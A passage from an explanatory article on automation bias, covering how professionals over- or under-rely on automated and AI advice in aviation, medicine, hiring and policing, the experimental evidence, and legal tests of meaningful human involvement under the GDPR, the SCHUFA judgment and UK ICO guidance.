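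If the letter was not in the file, the doctor makes the same prescription and the patient suffers the same reaction, but there is no automation bias because there was no contrary evidence to find. Jovchevski and colleagues make the same point about two pilots who follow the same wrong navigation instruction, one with instruments that visibly contradict it and one without. But the warning may be on another of the hospital's systems, as in the Wolverhampton death, and a doctor who could have checked that system or telephoned a relative may still have had accessible evidence.

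Jovchevski and colleagues do not count errors caused by an unreasonable workload as automation bias. For example, a doctor with forty patients in one night might miss a letter that was technically available in a patient's file, because nobody could read forty files in that time. This exclusion fits their view of the weak form of automation bias as negligence, since it makes little sense to blame a person for omitting a check that the job made impossible.

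Jovchevski and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in the Gaza war to produce lists of potential targets. Analysts reportedly approved some of these targets within seconds. If the analysts had no time to verify them, Jovchevski and colleagues argue, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system, not automation bias. Excluding such cases from automation bias therefore shifts the blame without reducing it. A hospital that staffs a ward with one doctor for forty patients, for example, could not blame mistakes on that doctor's psychology.

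Excluding mistakes made under an unreasonable workload is sensible for assigning blame but odd as psychology. Kazim and Tomlinson list heavy mental load among the conditions that make automation bias more likely, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed. Under the exclusion, a moderately heavy workload can cause automation bias, but the same mistake no longer counts if the workload is very heavy, even though the doctor with forty patients may have reasoned exactly as a doctor with twelve would. Jovchevski and colleagues do not say when a workload becomes unreasonable, so a tribunal would have to decide.

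### Ideas that are easy to confuse with it

Complacency, the concept closest to automation bias, means watching an automated system less carefully than one would watch the same task done by hand, and so missing its failures. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that they overlap and that attention is central to each. Complacency typically arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It describes how someone supervises a system over time, so a doctor could be complacent for months before a wrong entry led to a bad decision. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that their weak form of automation bias is hard to distinguish from complacency.

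Relying on an output is reasonable when a careful member of the profession would have followed it in the same circumstances. Jovchevski and colleagues think deference can be justified. They accept that human intervention may even be undesirable when a system reliably does much better than people at a task that people cannot check in a reasonable amount of time.

People may also follow a system they do not trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools predicted behaviour well but preferred to use them because this reduced their own professional risk. Training people to be more sceptical of computers would not stop this kind of self-protection, because they already doubt the tools.

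Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which someone rejects or discounts an output they should have followed. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists overconfidence in one's abilities and distrust after past mistakes among its possible causes. A doctor who dismisses a correct penicillin alert because the last twenty were false makes this error. Dismissing the twenty false alerts was not algorithm aversion, because the doctor should not have followed them.

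Selective adherence means following outputs when they match a stereotype. Kazim and Tomlinson describe three Dutch studies by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, with 2,854 participants in total, in which people decided whether to renew teachers' contracts. They saw a written evaluation and a numerical prediction of each teacher's performance. Some were told that an algorithm had produced the number, and others were told that a person had. People did not follow the algorithm more than the person in any of the studies. In the second study, however, they were more likely to act on a low score when the teacher had a traditionally Moroccan name.

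The comparison with a human adviser is also a stricter test than Skitka's comparison with no adviser. If people follow a bad number just as readily when a colleague supplies it, they may be deferring to advice in general. An organisation that counted only how often its staff followed the algorithm would miss selective adherence, because staff might follow it at a normal rate overall and still treat teachers with Moroccan names worse.

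Algorithmic bias is a fault in a system's output. The loan officer's system was biased because its data included too few gig workers, and the officer passed that bias on to the applicant by deferring to the system. Algorithmic bias and automation bias can each occur without the other. A more careful officer might have corrected the biased rating, and a careless officer can over-rely on even an accurate score by ignoring everything it leaves out. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, add that automation bias is not a social bias like race or gender bias, since psychologists explain it mainly by where people direct their attention.

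### How much reliance is too much?

"Over-reliance" means more reliance than was right, so using the word requires a standard for how much reliance is right. Skitka provided one in the flight simulation by telling the students that their gauges were always accurate and the aid was sometimes wrong, so following the aid was a mistake whenever the two conflicted. Doctors get no such assurance about old letters, and most recorded penicillin allergies are probably wrong.

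Current research on AI advice usually uses an answer key. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, so appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. A person who rejected everything would catch every error, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test has to count correct outputs left alone as well as errors caught.

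These definitions work well for scoring an experiment, but they are harsh on someone who couldn't know when the advice was wrong. If a doctor and a system disagree about 100 patients, and the system is right about 70 of them but the doctor can't tell which, the doctor will make 70 correct decisions by always following the system and 30 by never following it. Yet a doctor who always follows it will accept incorrect advice 30 times and score badly for over-reliance. Skitka's students were in a similar but milder position. Those with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, against 84 for those without it, although the aid also led them into errors that the others avoided. The criticism of them is still fair, because they could have done even better by checking their gauges.

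Calling something automation bias therefore partly describes what a person did and partly judges it. Whether the doctor opened the letter is a question of fact, but whether they should have depends on how often such letters matter, how long they take to find and what the other patients needed. A psychologist has no special authority on the last of these.

This becomes a practical problem once a law adopts the word, as the European Union's AI Act does in its rules on human oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. Psychologists usually establish a bias from many decisions. A legal case may concern only one, which Laux and Ruschemeier warn will rarely be enough to prove the bias.

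They also point out that calling a decision biased assumes we know what the unbiased decision would have been. In their example, a recruitment system's maker treats a result as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the best-performing group's. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the maker's test. The employer may still think the result is fair because the numbers are so small, and courts applying EU discrimination law have relied more on context than on statistics. A manager who approves the list has over-relied on the system by the maker's standard, but perhaps not by another. There is no outside standard for the outcome of a legal case, because only another legal procedure can establish whether it was right.

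A tribunal could easily reason in a circle here. It might infer from the harm that the doctor relied too much on the record, call that reliance automation bias, and then use the label as a psychological explanation for why the doctor was at fault. The tribunal would still have to justify its finding that the doctor should have checked, and the label would add nothing to that finding.

A law that mentions only one of the two opposite errors may push people towards the other. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that makers of AI systems could have an incentive to design them so that users correct the output too often. They think lawmakers may have accepted some human error in order to keep humans making the decisions. Those errors would harm the organisations that use the systems and the people whose cases a reviewer wrongly changed.

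## How often professionals defer to systems, and what changes it

In most experiments on automation bias, the researchers plant the wrong outputs, so they know when a person should have ignored the system. The results vary widely. In one simulator study, three-quarters of the pilots shut down the wrong engine on a computer's advice, while in a recent trial with pathologists, readers adopted an AI system's mistake in about one in 440 observations. Much of this variation comes from how often the system was wrong, how hard it was to check and what the researchers counted.

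### From cockpits to scans

In a 1992 study, which Jovchevski and colleagues summarise, Mosier and colleagues tested pilots in a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist instructed the pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Other cockpit instruments contradicted it, but 75% of the pilots complied. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake, so some of those who followed the automated one would probably have chosen the wrong engine without it.

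Students in Skitka's flight simulation followed an average of 3.92 of the automated aid's six wrong instructions, although they knew that their gauges were more reliable. Almost a quarter of them followed all six. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. When the aid worked properly, its users responded correctly to 83 of the 88 events, compared with 72 for the other students.

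In 2012 Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed 74 studies from several fields and called automation bias "fairly robust and generic". Kazim and Tomlinson, who cite the review, point out that people also under-use automated systems, and that nobody should assume the bias is present whenever an official works with a computer.

In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Part of each gap may be due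 to correct suggestions helping the radiologists, rather than wrong ones misleading them.

Wang and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised crossover study in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn ligament on knee MRI scans with and without AI. According to Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors the clinicians made with AI assistance. This is a share of errors, not of scans, so a clinician who made 11 mistakes in 1,000 scans, five of them by following the AI, would have the same percentage.

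*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial with 5,264 observations in which pathologists saw an AI model's prediction. The prediction was wrong in 120 of these, or 2.3%. In 12 observations the pathologist adopted the wrong answer and did worse as a result. That is 0.2% of all the observations but 10% of those in which the model was wrong. If the model had been wrong in 30% of cases, like the one in the mammography study, the same 10% would have meant harm in 3% of cases. An accurate system can therefore do little damage even if its users seldom question it, and a rate of deference is little guide to safety without the system's error rate.

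### Doctors and language models

Newer trials test language models, which give advice in fluent prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that such prose makes answers sound more certain than they should, but found no study that tested this directly.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, ordinary reference sources or both. Half the doctors could see the model's real advice, while the other half could see a version in which the researchers had inserted serious errors for three of the six cases.

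Doctors offered the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the faulty advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of each group chose to consult it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

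The averages probably understate the gap in the altered cases because they also include three cases with good advice. If the whole 14-point difference came from the altered cases, the gap in those would be about 28 points. The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show how many of the doctors would have missed the same diagnoses alone. ChatGPT-4o is an old model, but this matters less than usual because the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

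In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries to answer 16 questions each, then showed them a language model's answer with citations to medical sources and let them change their minds. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

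The doctors could tell good advice from bad to some extent. When a doctor was wrong and the model was right, the doctor switched to the model's answer 64.3% of the time. When the doctor was right and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the correct answer in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%) and gave it up in the rest. If the doctors had deferred blindly, the first percentage would have been near 100 and the second near zero.

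Doctors can also make too little use of a good model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) studied 50 American doctors, giving some access to GPT-4 and the rest only conventional resources. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the doctors' diagnostic reasoning, but GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with only conventional resources. Some doctors may have disregarded its advice, and others may have asked it poor questions.

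Doctors did better in later trials. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises one in which doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patients' care, though they took longer. In another, from 2026, doctors did better with AI whether they consulted it before or after forming an opinion. Doctors working with the model did not clearly outperform the model alone in either trial. In a study of hormone disorders, *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors seldom dropped a correct diagnosis when the system erred, but they sometimes failed to adopt a correct suggestion.

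### People who discount the computer

Most of these experiments did not test whether participants would have followed a human adviser just as readily. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc made that comparison in their Dutch studies of teachers' contracts and found no extra deference to algorithms. In the third study, civil servants followed the algorithm less than they followed the human expert. Kazim and Tomlinson report that a likely reason was press coverage, shortly before that study, of a scandal in which the Dutch tax authorities used an algorithm that took account of nationality to select childcare benefit claims for scrutiny.

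Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also suggest that their participants had little experience of such algorithms, unlike pilots, who use reliable automation every day. Officials might therefore defer more as the systems become routine.

Judges may also follow scores selectively, as participants in the second Dutch study did when a teacher had a Moroccan name. Kazim and Tomlinson describe Albright's research on bail in Kentucky, where judges saw a risk score and a recommendation but could depart from the recommendation. They imposed harsher conditions than recommended more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. This was partly because judges in whiter counties were more receptive to the scores, but individual judges also treated moderate-risk Black and white defendants differently.

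Other experiments found a preference for algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, report six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. In *Putting a human in the loop*, 66% of participants who had to delegate a prediction chose an algorithm over a person, although the researchers had told them the two were equally accurate. Participants also followed the algorithm's recommendations more closely than almost identical ones from people.

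People can follow a system's advice more closely than a person's and still give it too little weight. Researchers often measure this weight on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely). *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* reports that participants in several of Logg and colleagues' tasks scored between 0.35 and 0.45. If an adviser is as accurate as the person being advised and makes different mistakes, the best weight is usually about 0.5. By that standard, these participants gave the advice slightly too little weight. National security professionals scored only 0.15 to 0.30, including on business forecasts and other subjects outside their expertise.

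Such discounting can be algorithm aversion. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on the topic found this aversion, and that it was strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors. That is a share of studies, not of people or decisions, and researchers looking for aversion may design tasks that bring it out. Jovchevski and colleagues cite work in which people avoided an algorithm after watching it make mistakes, even though it performed better than they did.

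### Workload and the effort of checking

People defer more when checking is hard. One explanation is divided attention, since a pilot who is flying, navigating and talking on the radio has little attention left to verify what the computer reports. But Lyell and Coiera's 2017 review found automation bias even in people doing a single task, such as looking for cancer on a scan or interpreting a heart tracing. Kazim and Tomlinson conclude from this work that automation bias depends on the mental effort of the whole job, including the effort of checking whether the system is right. When that effort is high, people may rely too much on a system even if they trust it little.

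A light workload is not necessarily safer. In research on electronic prescribing, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera later found that too little mental effort may also increase reliance, perhaps because people stop concentrating. Kazim and Tomlinson suggest that people may work best with a system at a level somewhere in between, but this idea can't yet be used to decide how many patients to assign on a night shift.

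Jovchevski and colleagues, drawing on Parasuraman and Manzey's review, report more automation bias when a system recommends a specific action than when it only helps with the analysis, and more when it does not indicate its confidence in each case. Kazim and Tomlinson cite evidence that people check an output more closely when missing a problem would have serious consequences.

### Experience

In the mammography study, more experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions less often, but even the most experienced group read fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI outputs more often than others do. Presumably specialists can recognise a bad suggestion more quickly, so checking takes them less effort.

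*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a much larger effect of training in simulated breast imaging cases. The more highly trained group had about one-eleventh the odds of automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). The study was small, and its participants read descriptions of images instead of the images, so the true effect could be much smaller.

Experience does not always help. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study in which experienced pilots missed more unannounced problems than inexperienced ones. Years of flying with a reliable system may have taught them to assume that no alert meant no problem. Most of these studies do not separate experience in a profession from experience with a particular system. A senior doctor may be new to hospital software that a junior doctor has used daily for two years. Experts' greater tendency to reject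 algorithms also makes the results harder to interpret, because someone who habitually ignores the computer will appear resistant to automation bias in any experiment where the computer is wrong.

### Explanations, citations and timing

Explanations often fail to help professionals spot a system's bad recommendations. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations can even increase trust in a wrong answer.

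Kazim and Tomlinson describe an older example from Dzindolet and colleagues. People at first trusted an automated aid, but lost that trust when they saw it make errors. Explaining why the aid might err restored their trust, even when the aid did not deserve it.

Chanda and colleagues found a similar effect with citations. After seeing the model's answer, each doctor judged whether the cited sources supported it. Doctors who were right when the model was wrong kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if the sources did not appear to support the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if a source did. Doctors adopted correct advice in 76.9% of cases when the citations appeared to support it, compared with 34% otherwise.

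Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign the supportive citations, and some questions may have been both harder and more likely to produce a misleading source. The doctors were also behaving sensibly, since the model was right on 92.9% of the questions where most doctors saw support in the citations, against 65.8% of the others. They had looked at evidence and been misled by it, so it is hard to say they simply trusted a machine.

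Timing also matters. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which doctors deferred more to an AI system if they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgment. They deferred especially strongly when a language model's explanation came first. The study of hormone disorders also found that doctors were more susceptible to wrong suggestions that arrived early. Asking doctors to record an opinion before they see the output may protect their independence, but it takes time and cannot work for an allergy field, which they need to read before deciding anything.

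### Warnings, training and second readers

General education about AI did not protect the doctors in Pakistan, but more specific warnings have done better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a similar trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests, plus a score and a red, amber or green light for each case. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without warnings, although the confidence interval was wide, from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

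The coloured light was based on ratings from three other language models, so a doctor who checked only the cases marked red would still be relying on automation to decide which answers to distrust. That doctor would miss any mistake all the models shared, because the light would be green.

Knowing exactly how often a system errs can also keep people's judgment steady. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes a task in which people looked for mines with the help of an automated detector. When the detector gave many false alarms, people who did not know this became more willing to report a mine, although mines were no more common, while people who knew the false-alarm rate changed their reporting very little.

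Adding a second person is a less reliable safeguard against automation bias than it seems. Both people see the same wrong output, and each may assume that the other has checked it. *Check the box!*, a study of hiring, summarises flight simulation research in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Teaching people about the bias and encouraging them to verify the system did improve performance.

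A system's output may affect professionals' decisions even when they doubt it. *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?* reports that a poor recommendation still seemed to influence the choices of recruiters who considered it unreliable. This evidence is only suggestive, because 35.8% of recruiters who received no recommendation also chose the least suitable applicant.

### Does accountability make people careful?

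Courts and regulators review professional decisions partly because they believe people take more care over decisions they must answer for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this belief in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Students performed a simulated flying task with an imperfect automated aid, and they could catch its failures by checking their other instruments.

The researchers held some students accountable for their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, how fast they responded or how well they kept the aircraft on target. They did not hold the other students accountable. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy showed less automation bias, making fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for speed or tracking did not have this benefit.

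That difference makes sense, because people judged on speed have a reason to skip the check. It also matters in ordinary workplaces. A hospital may review a doctor's prescribing for accuracy only after something goes wrong, but measure every week how quickly the doctor's patients leave the emergency department. The weekly measure could easily have more influence on what the doctor does.

Jovchevski and colleagues report only a weak link between commission errors and a belief that computers make better decisions, so accountability probably helped in the students' experiment mainly by keeping people attentive.

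Professionals responded differently from students. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline-style flight scenarios to pilots used to highly automated cockpits, and imposing accountability on them had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this only in a post hoc analysis, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Working pilots may also already feel so accountable for their passengers that a researcher's instructions add little.

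*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a later experiment in which accountability helped. In simulated combat, 52 students had to tell friends from enemies with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, except when the researchers had made them accountable.

Merely reminding people of their responsibility may achieve nothing. In the hiring experiment in *Check the box!*, people chose applicants using an AI dashboard. Those whom the researchers warned about possible system errors checked more thoroughly, but those told that they were responsible for the decision did not. A sentence in a hospital policy reminding doctors that they remain responsible is more like the second message than the first.

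Incentives to perform well can also make people less likely to follow good advice. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* describes experiments by Arkes and colleagues in which people could use a simple rule to make predictions. Participants with an incentive to do well used the rule less and performed worse. When the researchers warned participants that abandoning the rule would hurt their performance, they used it more. Presumably the incentive made people try harder, which led them to rely on their own judgment.

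Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, apply similar reasoning to accounting. They expect people to examine an adviser more critically when they are more accountable, as when a company reports its figures instead of using them internally. A good but imperfect accuracy rate may then reassure people less, particularly if the adviser is an algorithm, because people forgive an algorithm's errors less easily than a person's.

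The accountability that helped in these experiments was specific, and people knew about it before they started. Professional review is often less specific. A doctor knows that a tribunal might someday examine a decision, but not which of thousands of entries and alerts it will ask about, and most decisions never reach a tribunal. The experiments give some support to telling professionals in advance that others will review the accuracy of their decisions, but much less to the idea that punishing one doctor after a disaster will make the next one check the record.

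### From the laboratory to the ward

The systems in these experiments were wrong unusually often. Almost a third of the later suggestions in the mammography study were wrong, as was half of the advice that one group received in the Pakistan trial. In ordinary work, people would probably soon stop using a system that failed so often. They would also have more opportunity to discover its weaknesses than someone who uses it for an hour. But if a real system fails only once in several hundred cases, its users may stop checking habitually, and each failure could be harder to catch. The percentages from these experiments therefore cannot be read as error rates in a hospital or an office, and it is unclear whether they are too high or too low.

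Other differences between experiments and practice could make people check more or less. No patient suffers if a participant misdiagnoses a written case, so participants may check less than they would at work. But they also know that researchers are watching, and they rarely have other patients to see or a ringing phone to answer. They usually have to answer from the material in front of them, whereas a working doctor can order a test, ask a colleague or wait until morning.

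Evidence from real work is scarcer and harder to interpret. Jovchevski and colleagues mention the US Army's Patriot missile system, which mistakenly shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 Iraq War, killing three crew members. The operators accepted its classification of the aircraft as threats even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. But investigators study disasters like this closely and seldom examine the occasions when an operator overrode the system in time.

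*Black Box Warning* describes a study of heart tracings in which clinicians received automated readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. They accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of the cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with drugs to control the heart's rhythm or prevent clots. A trained person can check a tracing fairly easily, and the clinicians did not accept the error in the other three-quarters of cases.

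## When a person's approval counts as a human decision

The clinicians who accepted a wrong automated reading of a heart tracing still formally made the diagnosis. This can matter a great deal in law because some rules apply only when a machine decides alone, and others allow only a doctor or an official to make certain decisions. An organisation may therefore have a lot to gain from having an employee click "approve". A court or regulator may have to work out whether the employee made a decision or merely passed on the output.

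The question arises in data protection, challenges to public bodies and disputes over health insurance. Data protection law has the most developed test. It requires meaningful human involvement, which means that a person took part in the decision and did not just approve a system's output.

### Article 22 and the credit score

According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), a French law of 1978 barred courts from assessing a person's behaviour by automated processing alone. The modern version of the rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or "similarly significant" effects on a person, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application.

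An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Health data and other sensitive information have tighter limits.

The scope of Article 22 depends on the word "solely". If any human contribution were enough to exempt a decision, a bank could avoid the rule by paying someone to press a button. The EU's data protection authorities ruled this out in their 2017 guidelines, which require human involvement to be more than "a token review". The authorities also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so it binds an organisation even if nobody objects. The European Commission later tried to change that reading, but Rijo's October 2026 account still gives the original text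 as the law.

A dispute about credit scores raised a harder problem, because the person and the machine were in different organisations. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. According to National Law Review's *CJEU rules GDPR prohibition automated decision making applies credit scoring*, SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that any harm came from the lender's independent decision.

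The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), disagreed. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, it held that a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract with the person. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the court relied on the account of lending given by the German judges who had referred the case, who said that poor scores led to refusal almost every time. The case then went back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law allowed this kind of scoring anyway, according to the law firm Michalsons.

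The CJEU treated the decision as made when the outcome became nearly certain, before any loan officer's approval, so it did not need to know what the officer had thought or how long they had looked at the application. This makes sense for the applicant, who could otherwise get stuck between a bank that doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores and an agency that owes no explanation because it made no decision. But the court set no numerical threshold for relying "strongly" on a score. A lender that follows the score in 95 cases out of 100 because it has checked and found the score convincing looks, from outside, much like one that never checks.

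In a simpler case, Uber's software automatically suspended drivers whom it suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. After complaints from 171 French drivers, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The fine also covered Uber's failure to tell drivers enough about the system. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the authority's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed the decisions first. Uber has stopped the practice, which ran from 2018 to 2022, and has appealed.

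Adding a reviewer might not have been enough for Uber. In a separate case in 2023, the company told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that its staff had taken part in decisions to deactivate several drivers for alleged fraud, but the court was not persuaded that their role had been much more than symbolic.

### The UK's new test

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and Articles 22A to 22D replaced its Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Under the new articles, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Whoever applies this test must also consider how far the decision depends on profiling, the use of software to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their health or reliability.

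The new articles also change what happens when a decision fails the test. Under the old rule, an organisation needed one of the exceptions before it could make a significant decision by machine alone. Now it usually needs only to provide safeguards. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) explains that an organisation using automated decision-making (ADM) must tell the person about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and have a human review it if they ask. Organisations therefore have much less reason to pretend that a human made the decision, though one that wants to avoid explaining itself still has a reason to do so.

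Hospitals have less freedom because the law still restricts automated decisions that use health data. They need either the patient's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and either a contract or legal authority. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the example of a hospital system that sorts arriving patients by urgency. The restriction applies if no person has a meaningful part in the sorting.

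The *Data Protection Act 2018* sets a parallel test for the police. They can withhold the safeguards for certain reasons, such as to avoid prejudicing an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision themselves, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable. The suspect may never learn of this review, and so would struggle to challenge it if it was done badly. The Act also allows ministers, with Parliament's approval, to declare that a certain type of case does or does not have meaningful human involvement. A minister could therefore decide in advance a question that would otherwise depend on what the reviewer did.

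For everyone else, the most detailed account of the test is the UK regulator's draft guidance of 31 March 2026, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under this guidance, the reviewer should look at the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, and should have the authority and discretion to change it. They need enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and should take account of the data and other factors behind the decision. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* describes the emphasis on the reviewer's capacity as the main change from earlier guidance on this point.

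The reviewer has to do this for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Helping to design the system doesn't count either, since that happens long before it deals with any particular person. In the draft's example of real involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee who keeps arriving late, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning.

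The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) presents this guidance as a consultation draft that will feed into a statutory code of practice on AI. The law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expected the final version before the end of the year, but on 13 November 2026 the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

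The 2026 draft does not mention automation bias in its explanation of the test or its list of risks, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act names it. In 2019 the regulator warned that automation bias could cause a system with a human reviewer to count as solely automated, according to Mondaq's *ICO blogs on meaningfulness of human involvement in AI systems*. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) reports that the regulator also wanted organisations to identify reviewers who routinely agreed with the system and could not show that they had really assessed its outputs. Reviewers also had to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system. The draft's explanation of the test includes neither of these last two points, although both would help to show whether a reviewer has authority in practice.

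The test would do little to help the patient in the allergy case. The doctor chose the drug, had the training and authority to choose another, and could have opened the rest of the file. The software only compared the prescription with the allergy field, and under the ICO draft, applying a simple rule that people set in advance does not count as making a decision. The doctor therefore made the decision, even if automation bias affected it. The test in data protection law is whether a person took a real part in the decision, which a careless doctor can still do.

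### When decision support decides

Recruitment shows how far an organisation's description of a system can differ from how its staff use it. More than 30 employers talked to the ICO about their hiring software between March 2025 and January 2026 for its *Recruitment rewired*. Most thought they were using the software as "decision support" because a manager looked at the scores and selected the candidates. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concluded that, in practice, employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

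In one of the regulator's case studies, software rates each candidate red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every score but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator treats these rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button.

The ICO's *Key findings* describes a company that gets around 10,000 applications a year for 100 places. If one manager spent five minutes on each, the job would take about 833 hours, or nearly five months of full-time work. Avoiding that work is a large part of why companies buy screening software. Some automatic rejections are not covered by the rules. If a form rejects everyone who answers "no" to a question about the right to work in the UK, the system has applied a fixed rule without evaluating anybody.

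These findings come from voluntary conversations, not an audit. The regulator does not report how many employers failed the test, and it did not examine what happened to candidates. It is also more cautious in its summary, where it says that many employers are "likely" relying on solely automated decisions. On the other hand, companies that volunteer to discuss their hiring with the regulator are probably more careful than average.

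The findings also cast doubt on what organisations report about themselves. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. It also cites a survey in which only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported automated decision-making, and suggests that the true figure is low because many systems keep a human involved. But most of the recruiters would also have said that their own systems kept a human involved.

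The regulator lets employers either give every candidate meaningful human involvement or admit that the software decides and provide the required safeguards. For the company with 10,000 applicants, the second option could easily be better for candidates. A manager who receives 200 challenges has time to read them properly, and the candidates can point out what the software missed. But this option only helps people who know they can challenge the decision and think it worth the trouble, and many rejected applicants will apply elsewhere instead.

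### Officials who follow a score

A computer's involvement in a public body's decision is not in itself a ground for judicial review, but Kazim and Tomlinson argue that several existing grounds could cover an official who defers too much to the computer. Suppose an official is deciding whether to stop a claimant's disability benefit, and the screen shows a high risk of fraud.

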